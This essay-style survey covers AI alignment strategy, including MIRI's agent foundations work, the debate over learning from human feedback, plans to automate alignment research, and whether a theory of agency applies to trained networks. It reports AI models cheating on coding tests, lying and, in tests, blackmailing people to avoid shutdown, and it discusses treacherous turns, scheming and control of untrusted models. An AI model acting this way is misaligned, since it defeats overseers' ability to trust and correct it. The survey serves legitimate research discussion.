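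The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorem prevents such a program from fully verifying a successor that has the same assumptions, so Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next. A program with *n* levels of assumptions can approve a successor with *n* − 1, and so on. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One of the advisers called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but neither adviser who reviewed it expected this problem to cause serious trouble for practical AI, which they thought would reason by rules of thumb or learn to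 reason through training.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it is mathematicians' main tool for describing what a program will do. He added that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of it, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The reviewers had not been asked to settle either question. Their reports are fairly good evidence that the theory was far from existing AI, but weaker evidence that alignment can succeed without that theory.

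The advisers were also not neutral, because all four co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.), a machine-learning agenda published the same year. But Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress.

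Dewey considered whether researchers might be ignoring MIRI because of its unusual style and its position outside universities. He believed this had happened to its work on decision theory, which he considered a very significant advance even though few philosophers had taken it up. He could rely on a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously, but he had no similar evidence for the rest of the programme. Later that year, a highly regarded machine-learning researcher provided some by writing a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the review as a main reason for a larger grant to MIRI, although on balance its advisers' views still left it sceptical.

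### Is good behaviour a wide target?

Dewey was confident in learning from people in large part because Christiano had argued that a roughly right grasp of human wishes is enough to make an AI ask before acting and not manipulate people. Christiano argued that even an AI with the vaguest understanding of people would know that they would not approve of it killing its user. He pictured the possible interpretations of human wishes as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of a huge crater of good-enough ones. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater should end up in the middle as people correct it.

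The worry is that strong optimisation will find the places where a model of human wishes is wrong, just as the nail factory's managers found the flaws in their quotas. Suppose an AI's model is right about nearly every plan, but gives one harmful plan in a million a higher score than any good plan. If the AI considers ten plans at random, it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a harmful one. If it considers ten million, the chance is above 99.99%, and it will choose any such plan it finds. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so the harm comes from the extra searching.

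Dewey's answer was that an AI that reasons as people do wouldn't search in this way. People don't usually go through millions of plans looking for one that scores well because of a mistake, and an AI that had learned their habits would do so only if people endorsed it. Asking for approval also helps, but only if the person can judge the plan. Otherwise the AI is like the student in Anthropic's comparison, who is more intelligent than the teacher. If judges tend to prefer a misleading answer, training on their ratings will teach the model to mislead them, which an AI in Christiano's crater is supposed not to do. Developers also haven't followed Dewey's proposal very closely. Much of the reinforcement learning they have added since rewards results, such as code that passes its tests, and lets the model choose how to achieve them.

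The claim also applies only to an AI that is trying to do what people want, not to the kind Soares and Fallenstein feared, which understands people well but has a different goal. Developers therefore can't use the claim to estimate how likely training is to produce an AI that is trying to do what people want.

Christiano later compared training to animal breeding. He thought that if people bred humans to be friendly and open to correction, those humans would quite likely keep these traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, he thought it might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that the target could be wide enough for moderately powerful AI and still too narrow for a superintelligence.

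### Learning from early failures

An experiment on a working system can quickly show that an idea is wrong, whereas a theorist may build on a mistaken assumption for years before anything contradicts it. Dewey relies on this difference in replying to the case for settling the foundations first, arguing that some unforeseen problems will probably appear early. Failures or unexpected difficulties in aligning weaker systems could show researchers which piece of theory was missing. They could then work on that piece instead of guessing in advance what they would need.

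But Dewey was fairly sure that weaker systems would not reveal what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to get its way. The early failures might also be too rare, come too late, or not point clearly to a gap in the theory. And he was unsure whether researchers who weren't thinking about advanced AI would recognise the failures. He thought that getting more researchers to think about advanced AI was one of the most valuable things anyone could do.

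In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, one reader suggested that competition might expose a deceptive AI sooner. An AI that expects a rival to take control first has less to gain by waiting, so it may act early, while people can still stop it. Another reader replied that an AI might wait even if its chance of success were tiny, provided it stood to gain enough.

Feedback can also mislead developers. As they repair the failures they can see, their models will look better on the tests, whether or not the hidden problems are getting smaller. This is close to Kosoy's objection to trial and error, and it is harder to answer than the claim that early failures won't happen.

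### The case in 2025 and 2026

Leike's experience at Anthropic in 2025 is an example of useful feedback. Early that year, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying, and he was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. By the end of the year, he thought the memo no longer held up. In Anthropic's tests, simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated one serious problem, in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down.

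In 2016, Christiano said that no approach to alignment was ready to implement. Leike now has methods that work on current models, but he thinks they work only while people can read and understand what the models produce. Once people can't, he expects alignment work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust" (an eval is a test of the model). His team spent much of 2025 working on overseeing hard tasks that have no clear right answer, but they made little progress and don't really know why.

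Leike has also chosen a more limited goal than Christiano. Christiano hoped for a method that would keep working through a series of AIs, each training a smarter successor, until they reached the limits of technology. Leike wants a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that they can trust to do it. He doesn't think people need to align a superintelligence themselves.

Others are more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in 2026 that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) more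 cautiously describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that this tells us little about the hard parts, because developers have not reached them yet. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources:

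- He gave 5–10% to pretraining producing a misaligned model on its own. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors and not like agents.
- He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally favouring a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate. This has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect.
- He gave 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world. An AI trained to run a company, for example, would do better if it gathered resources and influence and kept itself running.

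The last of these closely resembles the profit-maximising company that Christiano described in 2016. Hubinger says developers have not yet done much training of this kind, although they are moving towards it. So the example Christiano used to argue for prosaic alignment remains largely untested.

Hubinger also pictures the target differently from Christiano, whose landscape already contained a very large crater. Hubinger wants developers to make aligned behaviour into a stable "basin", deep enough to hold a model even when some parts of its training push it the other way. He is encouraged by an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about an AI with a particular set of bad habits. When they then trained the model to show some of those habits, it picked up the others as well. If good traits also come in sets, developers could train for the ones they can check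 and get some of the others without training for them directly.

Hubinger also expects that developers will eventually be unable to tell reliably whether a trained model is aligned, so they will have to pick a training method that they trust to work the first time. To prepare for this, he wants researchers to build models with known flaws and learn to predict which kinds of training produce or remove them. He also wants better interpretability tools, since a more capable model may become better at acting aligned during a test without becoming better at hiding the thought that it is being tested. Kosoy wants a theory of agents for much the same reason, to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody can safely test, but Hubinger hopes to learn enough from experiments.

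## The plan to use moderately powerful AI to finish the foundations

Jan Leike wants a model that can take over his team's research, so that people never have to align a superintelligence themselves. The idea behind this, which is more than a decade old, is that if better minds are coming, people can leave the hardest questions to them and focus on making sure those minds turn out well.

### From Bostrom's advice to the alignment MVP

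Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this plan in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He expected a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced intelligence, to outperform today's thinkers on fundamental questions in science and philosophy. For many of these questions, it matters little whether the answer comes now or a few decades later. People could therefore postpone them and work first on getting competent successors.

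Bostrom advised leaving other problems to our successors, but he thought alignment couldn't wait. The bootstrapping plan postpones part of alignment too, which creates a difficulty his advice avoided, because the AI systems would have to do some of the research needed to tell whether they should be trusted.

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, described a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He meant an AI that could do alignment research well enough to help align the systems after it. The following year, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith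 calls this kind of goal a waystation, meaning an intermediate milestone that makes the final goal much easier to reach.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike continued to pursue the idea at Anthropic.

MIRI's leaders had chosen a different waystation by then. In January 2024, Nate Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them to computers, so that smarter people could solve the problem. This plan also leaves the foundations to smarter minds, but those minds would start with human motives. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, though he doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they sound. People feel safe around one another largely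 because no individual has much chance of taking over the world, but an enhanced person might.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a detailed case for the AI version. He defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one using human labour alone and one that builds an alignment MVP first.

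The MVP route is available whenever people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, and perhaps in other cases too. An aligned research AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the research AI and then have its help with the rest. If people could not succeed on their own, they might still manage to build the research AI, and it might help them finish.

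This comparison covers what people are able to build but leaves out the risks along the way. On the human route, nobody has to run a powerful AI until the theory is finished, whereas on the MVP route, developers run many copies of a system as capable as the best researchers and rely on direct methods to keep it safe. Someone with fifty years to spare could reasonably choose the human route, as Vanessa Kosoy does. Carlsmith's case is much stronger if time is short, and he thinks it unwise to count on long timelines or a sustained global pause.

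The plan can also look circular, because it seems to need a theory of alignment to build the AI that will produce the theory. Carlsmith answers by dividing alignment research into empirical and conceptual work. In empirical work, such as testing whether a training method reduces lying, experiments regularly correct researchers' mistakes. People have to judge conceptual work mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles whether it is right. He counts logical induction, the market-based theory of uncertainty about mathematics, as conceptual. Although its theorems have been proved, no proof can show that its definitions capture what matters about reasoning.

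Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP requires a lot of empirical work but no major conceptual advance. He compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require its builders to do much physics. Developers would automate empirical research first, then use the automated research to improve their methods for judging and trusting AI on conceptual questions.

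That answers the objection that the plan is circular, if he is right about what the first research AI requires. It also puts agent foundations near the end of the plan. Researchers would hand over foundational work later than alignment research in general, because they would let AI take over experiments well before they trusted it with the theory of agents.

### The loop

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as a loop. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute and are worried about the plan, but their outline is close to what its supporters have in mind.

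1. Developers align system N with direct methods and check that it is not scheming, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of N work with human researchers on how to align its successor, N+1.
3. The researchers combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that N+1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy N+1, which joins the workforce that will study N+2.

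Supporters hope that each AI system will always be able to align the next, provided the next is only a little more capable. Early on, AI systems run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people choose the research directions and write the safety assessments. Later, AI systems propose new lines of research and write more of the assessments, while people act more like a research funder, reading the results and deciding what to support next.

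A mistake in one turn can spoil all the later ones, because a misaligned N+1 would help to judge N+2. As a rough illustration, if each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). This is a good reason to finish the foundations early in the process, because with a theory that applied to any capable system, developers would no longer have to rely on a long chain of assessments.

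Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something close to one turn of the loop. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and power-seeking, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus was slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index that combines many ability tests. The early version had received some alignment training, but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

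Sonnet could write new training examples but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. Chen and colleagues scored each result with an automated audit, which puts a model in simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They rejected any set that made one of the ten problems significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to notice tests or refuse harmless requests. With the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65%. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

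So a somewhat weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one when the failures are known and their frequency can be measured. But Sonnet was trying to reduce the same ten failures that the audit measured, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. No comparable measure exists for progress on a theory of agents.

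### Four conditions

For the loop to finish the foundations, four things have to be true:

1. System N is safe enough to use.
2. N is able enough to make real progress on the theory.
3. People can check its work.
4. Developers wait long enough to use the results before they build something much stronger.

Carlsmith sees three ways to make N safe enough. The early research AIs might not scheme by default, which he finds plausible if they resemble current models. Developers might find the scheming and train it out. Or they might get good research from a scheming AI by restricting what it can do and examining everything it produces. He finds this last option scary and would use it only until the AI's research helped rule scheming out. It also suits work on the foundations poorly, because it relies on people recognising bad research from the research alone. One of the main disputes in the field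 is whether direct methods can make N safe enough.

Carlsmith expects that any AI that could take control from people could also do top-level alignment research. He points out that such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually, to make sure its successors shared its goals. If he is right, someone will probably have an AI that can do this research for at least some time before it is too late.

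This is some reason to expect a handover window, but only a weak reason to expect one for foundational work. An AI might be able to break into computers and manipulate people before it could solve a problem in decision theory that specialists have failed to solve for decades. Carlsmith mentions that developers may concentrate on automating AI research and leave other sciences until later. AI might then become good at hard-to-score subjects only as a by-product of much greater general ability, when scheming is more likely. The window for foundational work could therefore be very short or might not exist.

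How much checking people need to do depends on how far they trust the system. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss faults the employee has hidden on purpose, so an employer with good reason to trust the employee can do a lighter review. Strong evidence about N's motives would help in the same way, although an honest system can still be wrong about a question that nobody knows how to check.

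The plan also requires developers to wait before building stronger AI, which is a less technical problem but just as serious. AI that can do alignment research can probably also speed up the development of stronger AI, and companies have an obvious reason to use it for that. Carlsmith thinks that trying to do a huge amount of alignment research during such an acceleration would be extremely dangerous, even with a good alignment MVP. Developers would also have to devote enough computing power and staff to the research.

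Alignment may also improve more slowly than capability. Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues trained small models for about half an hour on one processor, so their AI researchers could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when a system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see these failures reliably.

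The outcome depends on which condition fails. If N isn't able enough and people can tell, they know they still lack a way to align N+1, which does no harm as long as they are willing to stop. If nobody can check N's work, people may believe they have a theory when they don't, and rely on it to build N+1. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as a serious danger even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

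### A time budget

Nobody has measured the quantities involved, but made-up numbers can give a rough sense of how much earlier work on the theory would help if all four conditions hold.

Suppose the foundations need 200 units of progress, and *n* researchers produce *n*^0.6 units a year. The exponent is below 1 because people duplicate one another's work and some steps can't begin until others are finished. A hundred times as many researchers would therefore make progress about sixteen times as fast.

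| Workforce | Units a year | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 10.5 | 19 years |
| AI labour worth 5,000 researchers | 166 | 1.2 years |

If the fifty people work for two years before the handover, they produce about 21 units. The AI workforce would have needed 21/166 of a year to produce the same amount, so two years of human work shortens its task by about 46 days.

The 46 days saved by the earlier human work matter only if the handover window lasts between 395 and 441 days, because the AI needs about 441 days to finish the theory without that work and about 395 with it. Outside that range, the earlier work doesn't change whether the theory gets finished. If the window is equally likely to be any length from zero to three years, the chance that it falls within the range is about 4%.

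That is a small chance, but it could be worth a lot if it means people align a superintelligence instead of losing control of it. Forty-six days could also matter to a company that is holding back while its rivals catch up, since it may find it much easier to wait thirteen months than fourteen and a half. An unfinished theory may also be useful, as John Wentworth expects his own to be, and then every extra unit helps a little even if the window closes early.

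The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which describes how well research parallelises. In the next table, only the exponent changes, and the project stays at 19 years of work for fifty people.

| Exponent | Time the AI workforce needs | Time saved by two years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.0 years | 116 days |
| 0.6 | 1.2 years | 46 days |
| 0.8 | 176 days | 18 days |
| 1.0 | 70 days | 7 days |

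The time saved is two years multiplied by (50/5,000)^*a*, where *a* is the exponent. It doesn't depend on the size of the project, provided the project is too big for the fifty people to finish first. The early work saves a lot of time if extra researchers help very little, but the AI workforce may then be too slow to finish within any likely window. If extra researchers help a great deal, the AI finishes quickly and the early work saves little time.

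This calculation treats AI labour as a larger number of researchers working at ordinary speed, though AI systems could also think faster than people. Suppose the same labour came from the equivalent of 500 researchers, each working ten times as fast. They would get in each other's way less, so they would produce about 416 units a year, and two years of human work would save them only 18 days. But some insights may need years of reflection that can't be sped up. If people do that work before the handover, it could save much more than 46 days.

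Money is less likely to be the obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their AI researchers costs roughly $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for its experiments, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five thousand of these AIs running day and night would cost about $175 million a year, which a large AI company could afford. But it is doubtful that such an AI would be worth as much as a human researcher on a problem with no score to improve.

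The budget also counts every unit of progress equally, but progress in discovering which question to ask may be worth far more than progress in working out the consequences.

### Nesov's argument for unfinished theory

In a short LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that theory can be worth producing even if people have no hope of completing it in time. Once AIs can do research, someone will have to decide what they should work on, and they can continue a line of research only if it exists in a form that people can point them to. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is enough for that. Without one, people would have to rely much more on the AIs' own judgement about what matters.

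Nesov sees this as a reason to work on agent foundations and decision theory even if timelines are short. He thinks it applies less to interpretability or AI control, which may be useful soon in any case. He also expects AI to take a line of research further if people already understand it well, so he wants as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before the handover.

In his argument, early work helps to steer the AI workforce, a role it doesn't have in the time budget. Suppose there are four promising approaches to the foundations, only one of them works, and nobody knows which. If the AI workforce divides itself equally among them, the right approach gets the equivalent of 1,250 researchers, and the theory takes about 2.8 years. If earlier human work had identified the right approach, the theory would take 1.2 years. Ruling out even one of the three wrong approaches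 would cut the time to 2.3 years, saving more than five months. These figures probably overstate the savings, because capable researchers would abandon a hopeless approach before spending years on it. But they show how a small amount of early work could save much more than 46 days.

Charbel-Raphaël, another writer on the forum, disagreed. He accepted that giving a future AI a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but he thought short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. If powerful AI is only a few years away, time spent on deep theory is taken from empirical safety work, or from policy and coordination. He also doubted that current work in agent foundations points in the right direction. If it doesn't, giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas. He suggested it might be better to give them less guidance of higher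 quality, perhaps about methods and ways of verifying answers.

His factor of ten is a guess, but it is close to what the time budget gives. Two years of work that replace only 46 days have lost about fifteen-sixteenths of their value, and with an exponent of 0.5 the loss would be exactly tenfold. A factor of ten seems about right for most ordinary theoretical work.

But the same discount applies to much of the work he would do instead. AI can already do some empirical alignment research, so two years of human effort on that may also save only a few weeks later on. The clear exception is anything people need before they can safely hand over research, since no later AI can go back and make the first system safe. This favours direct methods, but only those that help with the first handover.

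The danger of entrenching bad ideas is harder to dismiss. In the four-approaches example, if people picked the wrong approach, the whole workforce could end up working on something that fails. Nesov's argument therefore depends on whether the people giving directions are better judges than the AI. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. That makes it risky to leave the choice to an AI that learned from human judgements, but it is also a reason to limit how much we trust the human choice.

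Chen and colleagues have some evidence on this from their main experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as the researcher and tried to fix smaller models. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. They compared 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

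This result is weaker evidence against Nesov than it looks, because both groups had first read the same survey of published research. Even the AIs without a human idea had a lot of human work to build on. In a separate test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the AIs closed about 21% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score without the survey, compared with 29% with it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference is only suggestive.

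Published work also strongly influenced what the AI researchers tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same approach from an earlier paper. On power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Nesov hopes for this kind of influence, while Charbel-Raphaël worries about it. On two of the other problems, the AIs switched to a different method once it scored better. In agent foundations, they would have no score they could use to find out that they were following the wrong papers.

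Each seems right about a different part of the work. Charbel-Raphaël's discount is reasonable for the many results that an AI could reproduce in a few weeks. Nesov has the better case for the smaller amount of work that makes a problem clear enough for someone else to take over. Neither showed how much of today's agent foundations work is of the second kind.

Charbel-Raphaël also wondered whether theorists like the argument because it excuses what they already wanted to do. That is a fair reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. Other readers pointed out that the argument assumes people will have a research AI they can trust. If the four conditions fail, nobody can safely take up the unfinished theory.

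Another reader compared agent foundations to research on ageing, where scientists follow the same people for decades. AI will be able to use the data from such studies but can't make the decades pass faster, so starting early helps. Not much of the work in agent foundations is like this. Most of it is thinking, which AI labour would speed up.

Nikola Jurkovic, also replying to Nesov, warned that AI companies probably won't assign their AI workforce to a line of research their leaders don't respect, even a promising one. He concluded that theorists should make their work credible to those companies and prepare to supervise AIs that do research. He would also put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

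Wentworth thought this overestimated the companies' control. He argued that no company has much of a lead, and that if even one keeps selling access to its best models, outside researchers can use them to work on whatever they like. Others replied that companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their strongest systems. If progress accelerates, a three-month delay in release could leave outsiders with a much weaker model than the companies are using. Theorists can't be sure which will happen, so it makes sense for them to learn to use AI systems well for research and to stay on good terms with the companies.

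### What to hand over

If the purpose of early theory is to direct later AI research, some kinds of work are more useful than others. One reader of Nesov's post thought that the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work at all. Together with Charbel-Raphaël's advice on quality, this suggests giving priority to four things:

- Problem statements that an outsider can understand and that are hard to solve by accident. The shutdown problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda is a good one.
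- Definitions, with an explanation of what each one is supposed to capture. An AI that chose its own definitions of "agent" or "goal" could prove impressive theorems about the wrong thing.
- Known failures and the reasons for them. The agent that searches for proofs and ends up taking five dollars instead of ten is worth recording, because the method looks sensible until someone works through it. In the four-approaches example, ruling out one dead end saved months.
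- Standards for judging answers, which people should agree on before they see any. Garrabrant and colleagues' market test for logical induction is an example, because mathematicians can check a proof that a proposed method passes it.

Researchers in agent foundations have already produced some of each, but often as a step towards a result. Writing them for a reader who can't consult the people who had the idea is a separate job. Academic papers don't do it well because they tend to leave out failed attempts and the reasons for preferring one definition to another. MIRI also has a policy of keeping most new results private, so those results can guide later AI researchers only if someone who has them shares them.

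## Whether a theory of agency would apply to real AI systems

An AI workforce can finish the theory of agents only if there is such a theory to find. The theory must also apply to the systems developers build, which are currently trained networks whose reasoning nobody designed. If either condition fails, foundational work is worth little, however long the handover window lasts.

### Momentum or fitness

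In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named part of this question "realism about rationality". People have since disagreed about what exactly is in dispute, which is why a wiki page on the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality*.

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists find fitness just as useful, but they can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects good reasoning to be like momentum, with a simple framework behind it and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo doubted this, mainly because human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy.

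He accepted that treating people as agents with consistent beliefs and goals works well in everyday life, but he worried about applying that model to a much smarter mind. The model might work in all but a few extreme cases, as Newton's physics does, or fail as badly as a caveman's intuitions about outer space.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, and that this made little difference to whether people should study it. Ngo hadn't expected that answer from MIRI's side. Biologists have no equation for an organism's fitness, but they have built on the theory of evolution to explain, for example, why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Demski wanted a theory of agents at least as good as the theory of evolution.

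Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people can use an inexact theory only when few steps separate it from the application. Doctors can infer from evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, which takes a single step. Building a search engine takes many steps, so each has to be reliable. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath because the addition practically always works, and other programmers can then build on the result. MIRI's theory would first have to change how people do machine learning, and the new machine learning would then have to produce a safer AGI. Shah guessed, without much confidence, that the theory would never be exact enough for this.

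Another participant pointed out that a computer keeps working when a few of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for some failures. A theory of agents with known margins of error might support further layers in the same way. Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful. Theories of why deep learning works on new data had mostly failed to provide such margins.

Demski's own model was computer security, where engineers try to base the argument for a system's security on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be true of the system someone actually builds, and that an inexact theory makes it hard even to state them for a trained network. He seems right. But he conceded that inexact understanding can help when people have to get something right the first time, as supporters of foundational work expect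 they will. So a theory as inexact as evolution could still be worth having, provided someone can connect it to trained networks.

Ngo later narrowed his objection. He could imagine discovering laws of how intelligence works. But he doubted that "perfect rationality" was a coherent idea, just as it's unclear what a perfectly fit organism would be, and he thought MIRI spent too much time on it. He seems to have changed his mind since. In a comment that appears to be his, under Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), he endorses something very close to the realism he used to criticise, and would even treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't argue for the new view there, so the comment is weak evidence that the view is correct.

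### Four jobs for a theory

Whether an inexact theory is good enough depends on its intended use. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for highly reliable agent design, which supporters and critics had often mixed together.

| Argument | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some of the results help with alignment, for instance by showing how a flawed decision procedure can fail | The work speeds up AI capabilities more than it helps alignment |
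| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts help developers even if no exact theory follows | Inexact ideas don't carry over to real systems, or other research clears up the same confusion |
| Precise specification | An exact theory exists, and people can use it to build a capable agent they understand | Good reasoning is messy all the way down, or the theory costs too much to use in practice |
| Prediction | An exact theory exists that shows roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | No theory covers every design, or its predictions don't help with alignment |

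The argument from incidental utility is modest, since it doesn't imply that this research is more important than any other. Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory for many years, has argued that studying it helps people understand how AI systems might fail. He has also given the risk of advancing capabilities as a reason he no longer works on it. Each of the other three arguments implies something much stronger, that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research.

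Rice and Manheim distinguish between specifying an agent precisely and predicting agents in general. To specify an agent, researchers need a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced system well enough to be satisfied with it, and they are free to design that system. To predict agents in general, they need a theory that does this for every advanced system, including a network that somebody else trained. If developers reach AGI by training networks before the theory is ready, a method for building a different kind of agent will probably come too late to help, but a theory that predicted any agent would still apply.

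Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, although critics sometimes attributed that argument to MIRI. John Wentworth does want a theory that predicts. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never work out one particle at a time. A commenter on Issa Rice's earlier post about highly reliable agent design (HRAD), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, doubted that anyone could have such a theory while AGI was still a new technology.

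In that post, Rice combined the stronger arguments into a single logical formula. The research is the top priority if A and (B or (C and D) or E), where:

- A is that direct work on machine-learning systems isn't promising.
- B is that even an inexact theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- C is that people can find an exact theory.
- D is that people can use the exact theory to help align AGI.
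- E is that people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

Refuting only one of B, C and E does not refute the whole case, but someone who is optimistic about direct methods can accept everything in the brackets and still reject the conclusion. A reader noticed that the formula leaves out a reasonable middle position, in which ordinary AI research will produce some of what alignment needs and people who care about alignment have to supply the rest. Agent foundations could then be an essential part of the rest without being enough on its own.

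Of the four arguments, deconfusion requires the least from a theory, but it is also the hardest to test, because nobody can say in advance how much less confused developers need to be.

### The record of the early theory

Daniel Dewey doubted MIRI's programme partly because he knew of no one who had used AIXI's axioms, or any other complete set, to fix a real AI system. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration for their work, but he thought this made a much weaker case than MIRI needed.

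Nate Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas AI researchers already used, such as preferring simpler explanations and searching through possible sequences of actions. His examples of useful basic theory were Claude Shannon's work on information, Alan Turing's work on computation, and Bayesian probability.

None of these describes a whole agent. Each one made a single idea exact, and engineers found uses for it that its inventors couldn't have planned. They are good evidence for deconfusion, but they don't answer Dewey's doubt about building or repairing an AI system from axioms. Soares could also pick them knowing they had succeeded. A commenter on Altair's essay makes the same point about mathematics in general, saying that most elegant theories never find a practical use and that people hear about the exceptions. Another reader replied that most experiments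 are forgotten too, and that a few successes of abstract thinking account for a large share of scientific progress. Both are right, so a list of famous theorists can't show how likely the next theory is to succeed.

Logical induction, which assigns market prices to mathematical claims, is a better test of what MIRI's approach can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues proved much more about it than the result on distant digits of pi. For example, suppose a fast program prints an endless list of true theorems, one a day, whose proofs are too long to find in time. A reasoner that meets their criterion learns to price each new theorem close to $1 around the day it appears. If it kept charging 90 cents, a trader could keep buying and collect a dollar each time a proof arrived.

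They also proved that such a reasoner develops accurate beliefs about its own current prices. It even becomes confident that its axioms produce no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, including when that length grows extremely fast. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because each claim covers only a finite number of proofs.

These results show that at least part of good reasoning follows exact laws, even when the reasoner's computing time is limited. Demski similarly replied to Ngo that logical induction describes how a limited reasoner improves, not only how a perfect one reasons. But the guarantees apply only to reasoners that meet the criterion, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that a network will meet it, which is the gap that worried Shah.

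Some evidence hints at a connection between AIXI and language models. A commenter on Altair's essay had predicted that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs, a task for which AIXI's way of weighting programs is the ideal method. The commenter reported that the models did reasonably well, and cited work by Peter Bloem in which pretraining on similar data made a model better at predicting text, but called the connection very loose.

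### What a capable agent must have learned

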